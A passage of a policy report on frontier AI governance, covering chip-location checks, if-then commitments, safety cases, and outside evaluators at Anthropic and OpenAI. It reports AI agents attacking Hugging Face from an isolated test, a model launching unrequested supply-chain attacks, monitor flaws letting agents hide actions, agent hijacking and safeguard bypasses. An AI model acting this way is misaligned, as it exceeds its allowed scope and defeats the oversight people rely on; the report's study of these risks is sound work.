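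of extra distance. A stricter limit would leave less room for cheating but cause more false alarms. The method also fails if someone extracts the chip's key and puts it in a computer near the server, or takes over the server itself. And it cannot find a chip that is switched off in a warehouse.

Avellar and Grunewald still rate the method as highly effective, because it can make smuggling more expensive even if it can be evaded. They estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run. The chipmaker would install the software and run the servers, and BIS could ask exporters or chip owners to carry out a check at any time. A failed check would not prove a violation, but BIS could use it to decide where to send its few inspectors.

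### What Congress and Nvidia have done about location

Congress has been moving towards requiring something like this. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The bill would also require chipmakers to report credible information about diverted chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In early December 2026, the bill was not yet law, but the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the annual defence act, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

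The bill may not lead to timing checks because, according to Eastland, the Commerce Department would have to require either location tracking or "inventory monitoring" for exported chips. If officials accept inventories compiled by the chips' owners as monitoring, dishonest owners could evade the rule much more easily than they could evade a signal from the chip.

Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking chips was untested and possibly infeasible. In December 2025, however, Nvidia introduced software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that can show where its chips are running. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, pointed out that an optional tool would do little against smuggling, since a smuggler could decline to install it. Nvidia later required it of cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status, according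 to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November 2026, just before its chief executive faced questions in Congress, the company said it would require all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software.

TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 processors but that Nvidia has not announced any penalties for refusing it. Nvidia has also not explained how it will verify locations during government audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The requirement shows that monitoring is practical when customers cooperate, but a shell company set up to smuggle chips is unlikely to cooperate.

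### Verifying or limiting use on the chip

Knowing where a chip is does not reveal what it is being used for. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper "What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?" proposes a way to check whether a developer has broken rules on large training runs. Chinchilla is a language model from Google DeepMind.

Each chip would occasionally record a snapshot of the weights it was working on, in a form that let inspectors match it to a training run without seeing the weights themselves. The developer would keep a record of every large training run, including its data, settings and intermediate versions. Inspectors would then choose some chips at random, read their logs and ask the developer to show which run produced each snapshot. They could check the answer by repeating small parts of the training. A snapshot that matched no declared run would be evidence of a hidden run, and the government,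 or the other parties to a treaty, would decide on the penalty.

Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. If a secret run used 5% of a developer's chips and left a snapshot on each, a random sample of 60 would miss all of them with probability

0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 0.046,

so the inspectors would have about a 95% chance of finding the run. But they could sample only chips they knew about. The plan therefore depends on tracking chips from the factory, which makes a registry useful even to people who care little about smuggling.

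Other mechanisms would stop forbidden uses instead of recording them. Under the quota system described earlier, whoever holds the cryptographic keys can punish a violation by withholding the next key. "Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" go further by placing a secure processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant case, where it monitors the chip's work and enforces rules that authorised parties can update. It might, for instance, block the chip from joining a cluster above a certain size without a licence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that strong guarantees of this kind would make location checks unnecessary, because governments could trust a chip to follow the rules wherever it was.

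These proposals are at very different stages:

| Component | State in December 2026 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that prove their identity | Built into recent Nvidia chips | Independent tests against owners who can open the server |
| Nvidia's location software | In use by customers | A published audit method and penalties |
| Timing checks with landmark servers | A basic prototype on the H100 | Secure software and a server network |
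| Government chip registry | Proposed | A duty to report resales, and help from foreign governments |
| Snapshots that verify training | Research design | Secure logging and an efficient way to prove how training happened |
| Flexible guarantees | Research design | New secure hardware, probably several years of work |

Avellar and Grunewald think governments and companies could set up timing checks within about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated two to four years in 2025, but that estimate was for agreements between states, which have more resources for cheating than smugglers do. The paper also expressed doubt that the H100 was secure enough to stop an owner from reinstalling older software with known flaws, and warned that governments might need to wait for new chips.

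Chip security is difficult because the likely attacker owns the chip and can take the server apart. No one seems to have published an independent security test of Nvidia's location feature. The closest evidence is an attack called TEE.fail, which American researchers announced in October 2025. With less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory, they extracted secret keys from Intel processors and used them to undermine Nvidia's protections for confidential computing. They did not extract an Nvidia chip's own key, so the attack does not defeat timing checks. But the attack is a good reason to test features like Nvidia's publicly before a treaty relies on them.

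### Customers, privacy and efficiency

Chips that transmit information about their owners may be harder to sell. In July 2025, Chinese officials summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip could track users or be shut down remotely, and the company denied that the chip had any such "backdoor". Foreign buyers who distrust American controls could turn to Chinese chips as those improve. Egan and Heim similarly feared that banning remote access altogether would reduce American companies' share of the cloud market.

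Verification might also increase sales, because officials who can check where chips are have less reason to refuse a licence. BIS now requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it considers the risk of smuggling there unusually high. Honest companies in those countries would gain most from a reliable way to show that their chips have not moved.

An instrument's effect on privacy depends on what it records. A timing check reveals roughly where a data centre is, which its owner has probably already told the exporter. Cloud providers already know how many chips a customer uses, for how long and how the chips are connected, so Egan and Heim's scheme does not require them to read anyone's data. But this information may not be enough to distinguish training a model from running one, or to confirm that a Chinese customer qualifies for the November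 rule's exemption for commercial recommender systems. Training snapshots would answer more of these questions but expose more of a developer's work. Shavit's plan limits the intrusion by exempting consumer devices and hiding the weights from inspectors.

The efficiency gains that weaken compute thresholds are a more basic problem, because a cluster too small to attract attention today may later be enough to train a dangerous model. Caputo adds that if progress stops depending on very large pretraining runs, more companies may reach the frontier, and regulators will have more to watch. Chip controls can therefore delay the spread of a capability but probably not prevent it.

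Rules that count chips remain more effective than rules that count training operations when developers put more computation into running their models, because the number of chips in a cluster doesn't depend on how they are used. Biden's revoked order included such a threshold for data centres capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. The November rule also measures capacity, but its much lower limit applies only to what restricted companies can rent.

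### Who holds the keys

Mechanisms that can stop a chip give great power to whoever controls them. If Nvidia or the American government held the keys, it could disable a foreign hospital's computers as well as an illegal training run, and a hacker who stole the keys could do the same. Officials might also use the power for purposes nobody originally intended, much as the Commerce Department stretched export controls to restrict Anthropic's models.

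Engineers could reduce this risk by splitting a key among several holders, so that a chip would stop only if, say, three out of five governments agreed. They could also publish the chip's security software so that outsiders could look for hidden functions. But splitting the key would let a few governments block action against one of their own companies. Nvidia avoided the problem by giving Fleet Intelligence no ability to disable chips. A government could likewise require location checks without requiring a way to disable chips, so it would not first have to settle who should be able to switch off another country's data centres.

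## Rules triggered by capability, and rules attached to companies

The limits in the November chip rule will need regular revision because chips and training methods keep improving. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) uses California's vetoed SB 1047 to show how quickly a fixed number can go out of date. The bill's training-cost threshold of $100 million made sense when legislators passed it in the summer of 2024. The following January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading reasoning model, after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the underlying model, excluding earlier research and experiments. Had the bill become law, California would have needed another statute to lower the threshold.

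Rules about safeguards have the same timing problem. A government could order every frontier developer to protect its models from the best foreign intelligence services, but Anthropic (2026) cites a RAND Corporation finding that this level of security is not currently possible. Yet a requirement that suits today's models may be far too weak for next year's.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton, Hadfield and 22 colleagues propose policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities. Strict duties would apply soon if progress is fast, and late or never if it is slow, so legislators could pass such a rule without first agreeing on how fast AI will improve. Until governments pass such rules, Bengio and colleagues want companies to make detailed promises that are also triggered by capabilities, and to let outsiders examine them.

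### One if-then commitment, step by step

An if-then commitment is a promise or rule that a specified safeguard must be in place once a model shows a specified capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, works through an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), where the worry is that a model could serve as the expert adviser a would-be terrorist lacks.

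1. The capability: the model can guide a malicious person through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon that would do catastrophic damage. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise.
2. The test: nobody can run the real experiment, so testers use substitutes. Volunteers can attempt similar laboratory work with a harmless pathogen. More cheaply, the model can answer questions that are easier than advising a real attacker, and if it does badly, it would probably fail at the harder task too.
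3. The threshold: with the model's help, the person would have a substantial chance of success, such as more than 10%. Because the tests are imprecise, the developer should act when the results suggest that a model is getting close.
4. The safeguard: determined users must reliably fail to get this help, which developers can check by red-teaming. Terrorists must also be highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights.
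5. The consequence: a developer without these safeguards may not release the model or even store it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development when warning signs appeared.

People who think this capability is decades away can accept the rule, because until then it requires little beyond running the tests. People who expect the capability soon can accept it too, because if they are right, the safeguards will also come soon. A company can also use the commitment to work out which security and safety staff to hire before it needs them.

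The second step is the weakest. Suppose that a model really does give novices a 10% chance of success. If 20 volunteers take part in a perfectly realistic trial, the chance that all of them fail is

0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.12,

so about one trial in eight would wrongly suggest that the model was harmless. Reducing that error below 5% would take 29 volunteers. Bengio and colleagues warn that tests can sometimes reveal a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, so they want large safety margins.

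*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a different objection. It imagines promises a cautious person might have made in 2020, such as to pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive behaviour. Models have since shown such behaviour or come close, and companies have not paused. The argument relies on hindsight, since nobody made that promise. But a capability that sounds alarming years in advance can look ambiguous when it arrives, and by then the developer has a commercial reason to interpret the evidence leniently.

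### Anthropic removes its pause pledge

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

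The policy had real effects. To meet its third level, Anthropic developed better classifiers (separate systems that block dangerous requests and answers) and activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the pledge. Part of its explanation was that its tests had led to a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Longer studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the danger became clearer, but they had moved slowly. It argued that pausing while less careful companies continued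 might make the world less safe.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It would then wait until it could argue strongly that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. Anthropic would then wait until it could do the same. Neither promise applies if even one careless competitor is close behind, although the pressure to cut corners is greatest then.

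The old pledge was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". A later version let it do so whenever a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments, led the work on the new version, which loosened the best-known example of them.

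Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some critics now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. Williams and Freund are more positive. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they note that it kept its existing safeguards. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that it had reached a threshold. Anthropic now publishes a report on its overall risk every three to six months, which covers some models it uses only internally. But the company still sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress.

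The trigger worked while the safeguards were manageable, and Anthropic rewrote it before reaching the capability levels where complying might have required it to stop. Anthropic then issued four more versions between April and July 2026. Frequent revision makes sense for a fast-moving technology, but the company's board approves the changes and no outsider can block them.

### OpenAI reaches its highest level

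OpenAI's first framework, also from 2023, used four risk levels. According to Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper, OpenAI said it would not develop a model further if the risk was still "critical" after safeguards. A 2025 revision dropped the two lowest levels and required safeguards during development for any model with Critical capabilities.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra was at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra was its first model at that level, and two days later it began releasing Astra to selected organisations. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and OpenAI limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers.

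The classification therefore changed how OpenAI handled and sold Astra but did not keep it off the market. Selling the model did not necessarily break even the 2023 rule, which counted only the risk remaining after safeguards. However, OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, decided when Astra met it, and judged whether its safeguards were good enough. Axios reported that the company was also planning to rewrite its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face.

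No law seems to specify both a dangerous capability and the safeguard that must accompany it. SB 53 makes large developers describe their thresholds and follow their published frameworks, but each developer chooses its own thresholds and may change them if it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days. Europe's voluntary code of practice is stricter. A company that signs it must define its own levels of risk in advance and not proceed with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. The European Commission can challenge the company's judgment of whether the risks are acceptable.

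Putting the trigger in a statute would stop companies from rewriting it and would bind their competitors too. Williams and Freund argue that if competition is the real obstacle, as Anthropic maintains, the company should campaign harder for regulation. But a statute would not make the tests less ambiguous.

### Safety cases

Safety cases deal with this ambiguity by putting the burden of proof on the developer. Under an if-then rule, stricter duties usually apply only after tests suggest that a model is dangerous, whereas a safety case requires the developer to show that the model is acceptably safe in a given setting. The developer makes a claim about the model's safety, gives evidence for it, and explains why that evidence is enough.

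Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot will not significantly help novices make a biological weapon. It argues that a classifier blocks dangerous requests and that staff who monitor accounts catch most of what the classifier misses. As evidence, it presents tests in which the classifier missed 1 dangerous request in 100 and the staff missed 1 in 20. If the two safeguards fail independently, the share of dangerous requests that get past both is

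1/100 × 1/20 = 1/2,000.

But if every trick that fools the classifier also fools the staff, the share is 1 in 100, which is twenty times worse. The test results are the same in both cases, so a reviewer has to check the argument as well as the evidence.

Bengio and colleagues propose that governments set the acceptable level of risk and employ experts and auditors to assess each case. Developers, who know their models best, would do most of the work and would be liable if their claims later proved false. The work should be easier for weaker models, whose limits are simpler to demonstrate.

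Anthropic's new policy moves in the same direction. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained, and it does not list the safeguards that future models will need. Anthropic accepts that companies will disagree about what counts as strong and thinks that third parties should ideally decide. OpenAI has called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. Moving the check from release to training would cover dangerous models that a company uses only internally. But if a developer approves its own safety case, it is still making the same promise, only in more detail.

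Other industries have used safety cases for decades, with mixed results. Britain adopted them for offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. Regulations passed in 1992 require an operator to submit a safety case, which the regulator must accept before the installation can operate. No British platform has had a comparable disaster since, but safety cases may not be the only reason, because Britain moved offshore inspection to a more independent agency at about the same time.

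The Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft is the usual counterexample. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although engineers had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long. They treated the safety case as paperwork and missed the main dangers.

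A developer that wants to release a model could make the same mistake, because it would start from the conclusion that the model is safe. It would also know less about its product than an aircraft maker does. Anthropic adds that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind a risk assessment, so reviewers would have to consider whether the models had manipulated the evidence. These are good reasons for someone outside the company to try to refute each safety case, but not for going back to a fixed list of tests, which would depend on much of the same evidence.

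### Attaching duties to the company

Regulators who use if-then rules or safety cases must decide which developers to cover. A government could regulate any developer whose model showed a dangerous capability, but then developers would have a reason not to look for one. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose basing the duties on the company instead. In their sample wording, a "covered frontier developer" is anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Such a company would have to test its models and report what it found, whatever the results.

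Large AI companies change more slowly than their models, so legislators would need to revise the threshold less often. The threshold would also be simpler to apply than a limit on training compute. With a compute limit, officials have to decide whether to count failed training runs or the computation one model uses to write training data for another, and when an updated model counts as a new one. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a company could report on all its models at regular intervals, and also before any decision likely to bring a large gain in capabilities or a serious risk.

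Some dangers do not come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method, an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor safety, or a company might quietly abolish the committee meant to stop a reckless release. Two models might also be more dangerous together than apart, for example when a capable agent can consult a weaker model that knows more about pathogens.

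Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with finance, where many duties depend on the size of the institution. A bank's mistakes can suddenly make a sound financial product dangerous, whereas a drug usually stays as safe as it was when it left the factory. The comparison with finance suits a company that constantly updates its models and has to keep watching for new attacks on them.

A company might try to avoid the rule by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Banking and labour law already have ways of treating related companies as one, and frontier developers are few enough that officials could notice an obvious attempt.

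A more serious problem is that the rule does not cover small developers with dangerous models. If costs fell by two-thirds each year, a capability that cost $900 million to develop would cost $100 million two years later. The first company to develop it could come close to the $1 billion threshold with a little other research, while a company that did so two years later would be far below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to the spread of dangerous capabilities among developers behind the frontier. They suggest investing heavily in defences for essential infrastructure, but still want special rules for the largest companies because new dangers are likely to appear first in their models.

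This suggests using a company's size to decide who must test and report, and a model's capabilities to decide which safeguards it needs. SB 53 already bases its coverage on both revenue and training compute, and Ball and Ramakrishnan consider mixed triggers a sensible intermediate step. A capability rule could also apply to developers of any size, although officials would have trouble finding the small ones.

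### Regulatory sandboxes

Officials who know which companies to regulate still have to learn which requirements work. They can test requirements in a regulatory sandbox, the kind of supervised pilot that Guha and colleagues recommended before any licensing.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the best-known sandbox in 2016. A company applies with a new financial product and agrees to limits on the test, such as the number of customers and the length, which is often about six months. It also plans how to protect customers if something goes wrong. The regulator can explain how its rules apply or waive some of them.

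In a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, economists including Giulio Cornelli and Sebastian Doerr found that companies that entered the sandbox raised about 15% more capital afterwards than those that did not, and that their chance of raising any rose by about half. This is good evidence that sandboxes help young companies find investors, but not that they lead to better rules or safer products. Some investors may have treated admission as official approval.

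The EU's AI Act requires member states to provide sandboxes for AI. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith will not be fined under the Act, but it remains liable for any harm it causes. This could work well for a diagnostic tool that a few hospitals test while doctors check its answers.

A regulatory sandbox is less suitable for the most dangerous frontier models than for financial products. A financial regulator can limit a trial to a few hundred customers and have the company repay their losses, but harm from a frontier model test may be harder to contain. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face from a test that was supposed to be isolated. Relaxing safety rules during such a test would make little sense. A frontier sandbox would be more useful for trying out methods of regulation, such as having two teams separately review the same safety case to see whether they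 agree. Companies could take part without being excused from any existing duty.

### Building capacity before rules

Winter and Bullock think governments should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now but prepare to regulate it well later, a strategy they call "radical optionality". They see a real possibility that AI will change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, perhaps within ten years. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how to control them, but governments will need to oversee a technology this important to the military. Governments cannot wait until the technology exists to start preparing, because recruiting experts and setting up secure ways of handling information takes years.

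Their proposals include:

- confidential reports to the federal government on developers' tests and security. Under an abandoned plan from the Biden administration, about five companies would each have had to send an email every few months.
- protection for employees who report a serious danger even if nobody has broken a law. The protections in SB 53 cover only staff responsible for dealing with catastrophic risks.
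- better pay for government experts, and a "reserve corps" of outside specialists whom officials could call on in an emergency.
- legal definitions of frontier models that an agency can update without a new statute.
- detailed voluntary security standards, which the government could make a condition of federal contracts.

They also oppose blocking state AI laws before Congress has decided what should replace them, because Congress might then do nothing for years.

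Most of these measures would cost developers little. Winter and Bullock would have governments spend almost without limit on them, arguing that even a 5% chance of improving such an important transition would justify the expense many times over. This argument has the weakness Broughel saw in cost-benefit analysis of extreme risks, and it does not help a government decide what its limited number of experts should do first.

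The main objection Winter and Bullock consider is that a government with more power to regulate will use it too soon or abuse it. They reply that better information and more staff are hard to misuse, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. Still, they leave wider emergency powers off their list because of this danger. As a warning, they cite the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think officials misused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation.

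The opposite danger is that preparation becomes a substitute for action. Winter and Bullock estimate that Britain's AI Security Institute has about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, yet Britain still has no law on frontier AI. They want governments to regulate once the need is clear, but Anthropic's experience with biological tests suggests that it may not become clear at the right time. They also list if-then rules among the flexible tools regulators could use. A legislature could pass one now, before anyone knows when it will apply, and let an agency decide when a model has met the condition. By then, the agency would have had time to collect developers' reports and hire people who could interpret them.

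## New public bodies and evaluators inside companies

Someone has to test a model before an agency can decide whether it has met a condition. In November 2023, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, whose staff would test unreleased models with the developers' permission.

### Testing by agreement

Developers may give Britain's institute access to a model before release, sometimes with safeguards switched off to show what an attacker who bypassed them could do. In a survey answer published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had worked with the British and American institutes. It said it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of o3 (versions saved during training) as well as the final release candidates.

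The institute's staff test mainly whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, whether it could escape human control, and how hard its safeguards are to defeat. In its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, the institute said its experts had found a general way around the biological safeguards of each of two models released six months apart. This took about ten minutes with the earlier model and more than seven hours with the later one, which had much better safeguards.

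After a bad result, the institute can warn the developer, brief ministers and publish its findings, but it cannot delay a release. On 28 September 2026, The Next Web reported the institute's results for a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, tested in a simulation with OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder tampers with software that other people will install. Because the classifiers were off, these figures don't show how often the public version would do harm. OpenAI had begun releasing Astra on 3 September, so customers were using it more than three weeks before they could read the results.

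The American institute began with much the same method but had less political protection. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with more emphasis on national security and shielding American companies from foreign rules. Wallsten writes in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* that the government "dismantled and repurposed" the institute in less than two years, and cites this as evidence that government bodies are politically fragile.

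The testing continued, so "dismantled" is too strong. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, the month after the change. CAISI's testers found two previously unknown security flaws and at first thought attackers could not use them. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time. A successful attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

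A June 2026 executive order kept sharing models with the government voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei called that month for compulsory third-party testing and an agency that could block dangerous models, as the FAA can ground aircraft. Lutnick's export-control letter to Anthropic the same month showed that the administration had not given up licences altogether.

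The European Commission's AI Office has stronger legal powers than either institute. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can fine a provider that refuses. But the office still needs staff who can run the tests, and the British institute has had longer to recruit them.

### Evaluators who stay

Outside testers have mostly seen models when they were nearly finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A misaligned model could do damage inside the company long before release, for example by trying to corrupt its successor. Much of the risk also depends on company procedures that a test of the model alone cannot check, such as whether monitoring covers every copy of a model in use. The Hugging Face attack happened well before outsiders usually begin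 testing.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately and called on governments to require it of other companies. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* quotes Altman calling the commitment "a great idea" and saying "we will do the same".

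Amodei's precedent is the placement of government supervisors inside large banks. Nuclear power may be a closer precedent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has traditionally kept at least two resident inspectors at each power plant. Its rules require the operator to give inspectors free office space and the same access as regular employees, and forbid staff from warning one another that an inspector is coming.

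| | Resident nuclear inspectors | Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them? | The regulator | The regulator | Anthropic and METR, by agreement |
| Who pays them? | The regulator, mostly from compulsory fees | The regulator, mostly from compulsory fees | METR |
| What can they see? | Whatever regular plant employees can | All of the bank's affairs | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can |
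| Who learns what they find? | Usually the public | Usually only the bank and regulators | The public, apart from redactions |
| What can follow a bad finding? | An order to shut the plant | Orders, fines or the removal of managers | Publicity |

METR can tell the public more than a bank examiner can, but no regulator backs it. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic itself makes the comparison with bank examiners and admits it is imperfect.

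Bank examiners do not always succeed, even with legal powers and much larger teams. In 2012, the main regulator of national banks had about 65 examiners working inside JPMorgan Chase when a group of traders lost about $6 billion. A 2009 review led by the finance professor David Beim for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that supervisors had become too deferential to the banks they oversaw. Embedded evaluators could also become too deferential, especially if they hope to work for an AI company later.

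### What evaluators have been allowed to do

The first trial of embedded evaluation at OpenAI began before either chief executive had made any promises. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August 2026. They found several weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not disclose what it had removed.

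Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, is much more open. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have offices, company hardware and access to internal systems. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may question them publicly without revealing what was removed. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published, so the terms seem to have improved during the negotiations.

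Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has the lowest of three planned tiers of access. It needs permission to publish its review of one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards.

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports his concern. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they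 warned had significantly worse judgment than human researchers.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms differ widely:

- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will study whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether tests can provoke this, whether it happens in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.
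- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, setting its own priorities within that run. OpenAI accepts that this is narrower than what METR had proposed.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests of alignment that OpenAI runs after training. It can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved.
- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

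In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Mother Jones objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the teams' members and chooses which employees they meet. A company can influence evaluators' findings by choosing whom they meet, even if it doesn't edit their report.

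Apollo's terms show how an evaluator can limit this problem. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers that information is missing, without revealing what it is, and explain how the gap affects its conclusions.

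Evaluators' financial independence is harder to secure. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies, though critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser, point to its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. Anthropic has also hired the consultancy Accenture and pays it directly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years.

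On the day Anthropic announced that partnership, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would struggle to meet this condition because it formed a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to sell AI services to large companies. Anthropic says the money for evaluations should eventually come from pooled or government sources, which would resemble the central fund in the Gujarat pollution trial. That trial also assigned auditors at random, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own evaluators.

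### The White House Accord

The accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September made outside evaluation a shared commitment. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company first monitors its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking. An internal team checks that these controls work and that any problems get fixed. An external auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls. The internal team and the external assessor both report to an independent committee of the board.

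The board committee may be the most useful addition for an evaluator without legal powers. A finding that goes only to the safety team can be ignored, whereas directors who have read it would find it harder to claim later that they did not know. But the accord does not name a common auditor or a testing method. The signatories are to develop standards together at regular meetings. Until they do, a company can meet its commitment with either a six-person team or a brief review.

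According to Gizmodo, Trump soon followed up on the accord by putting Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October. An executive order issued with the accord gave officials 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence", the term the administration now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The definition could matter a great deal if Congress later used it to decide which companies a law covers. The government may also turn the accord's voluntary terms into law (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

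Anthropic and OpenAI have both presented their new evaluators as part of carrying out the accord. The accord is a convenient standard for OpenAI, because it asks for an independent assessment, while Altman had promised employee-like access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in the same week, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

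### Agreeing to slow down

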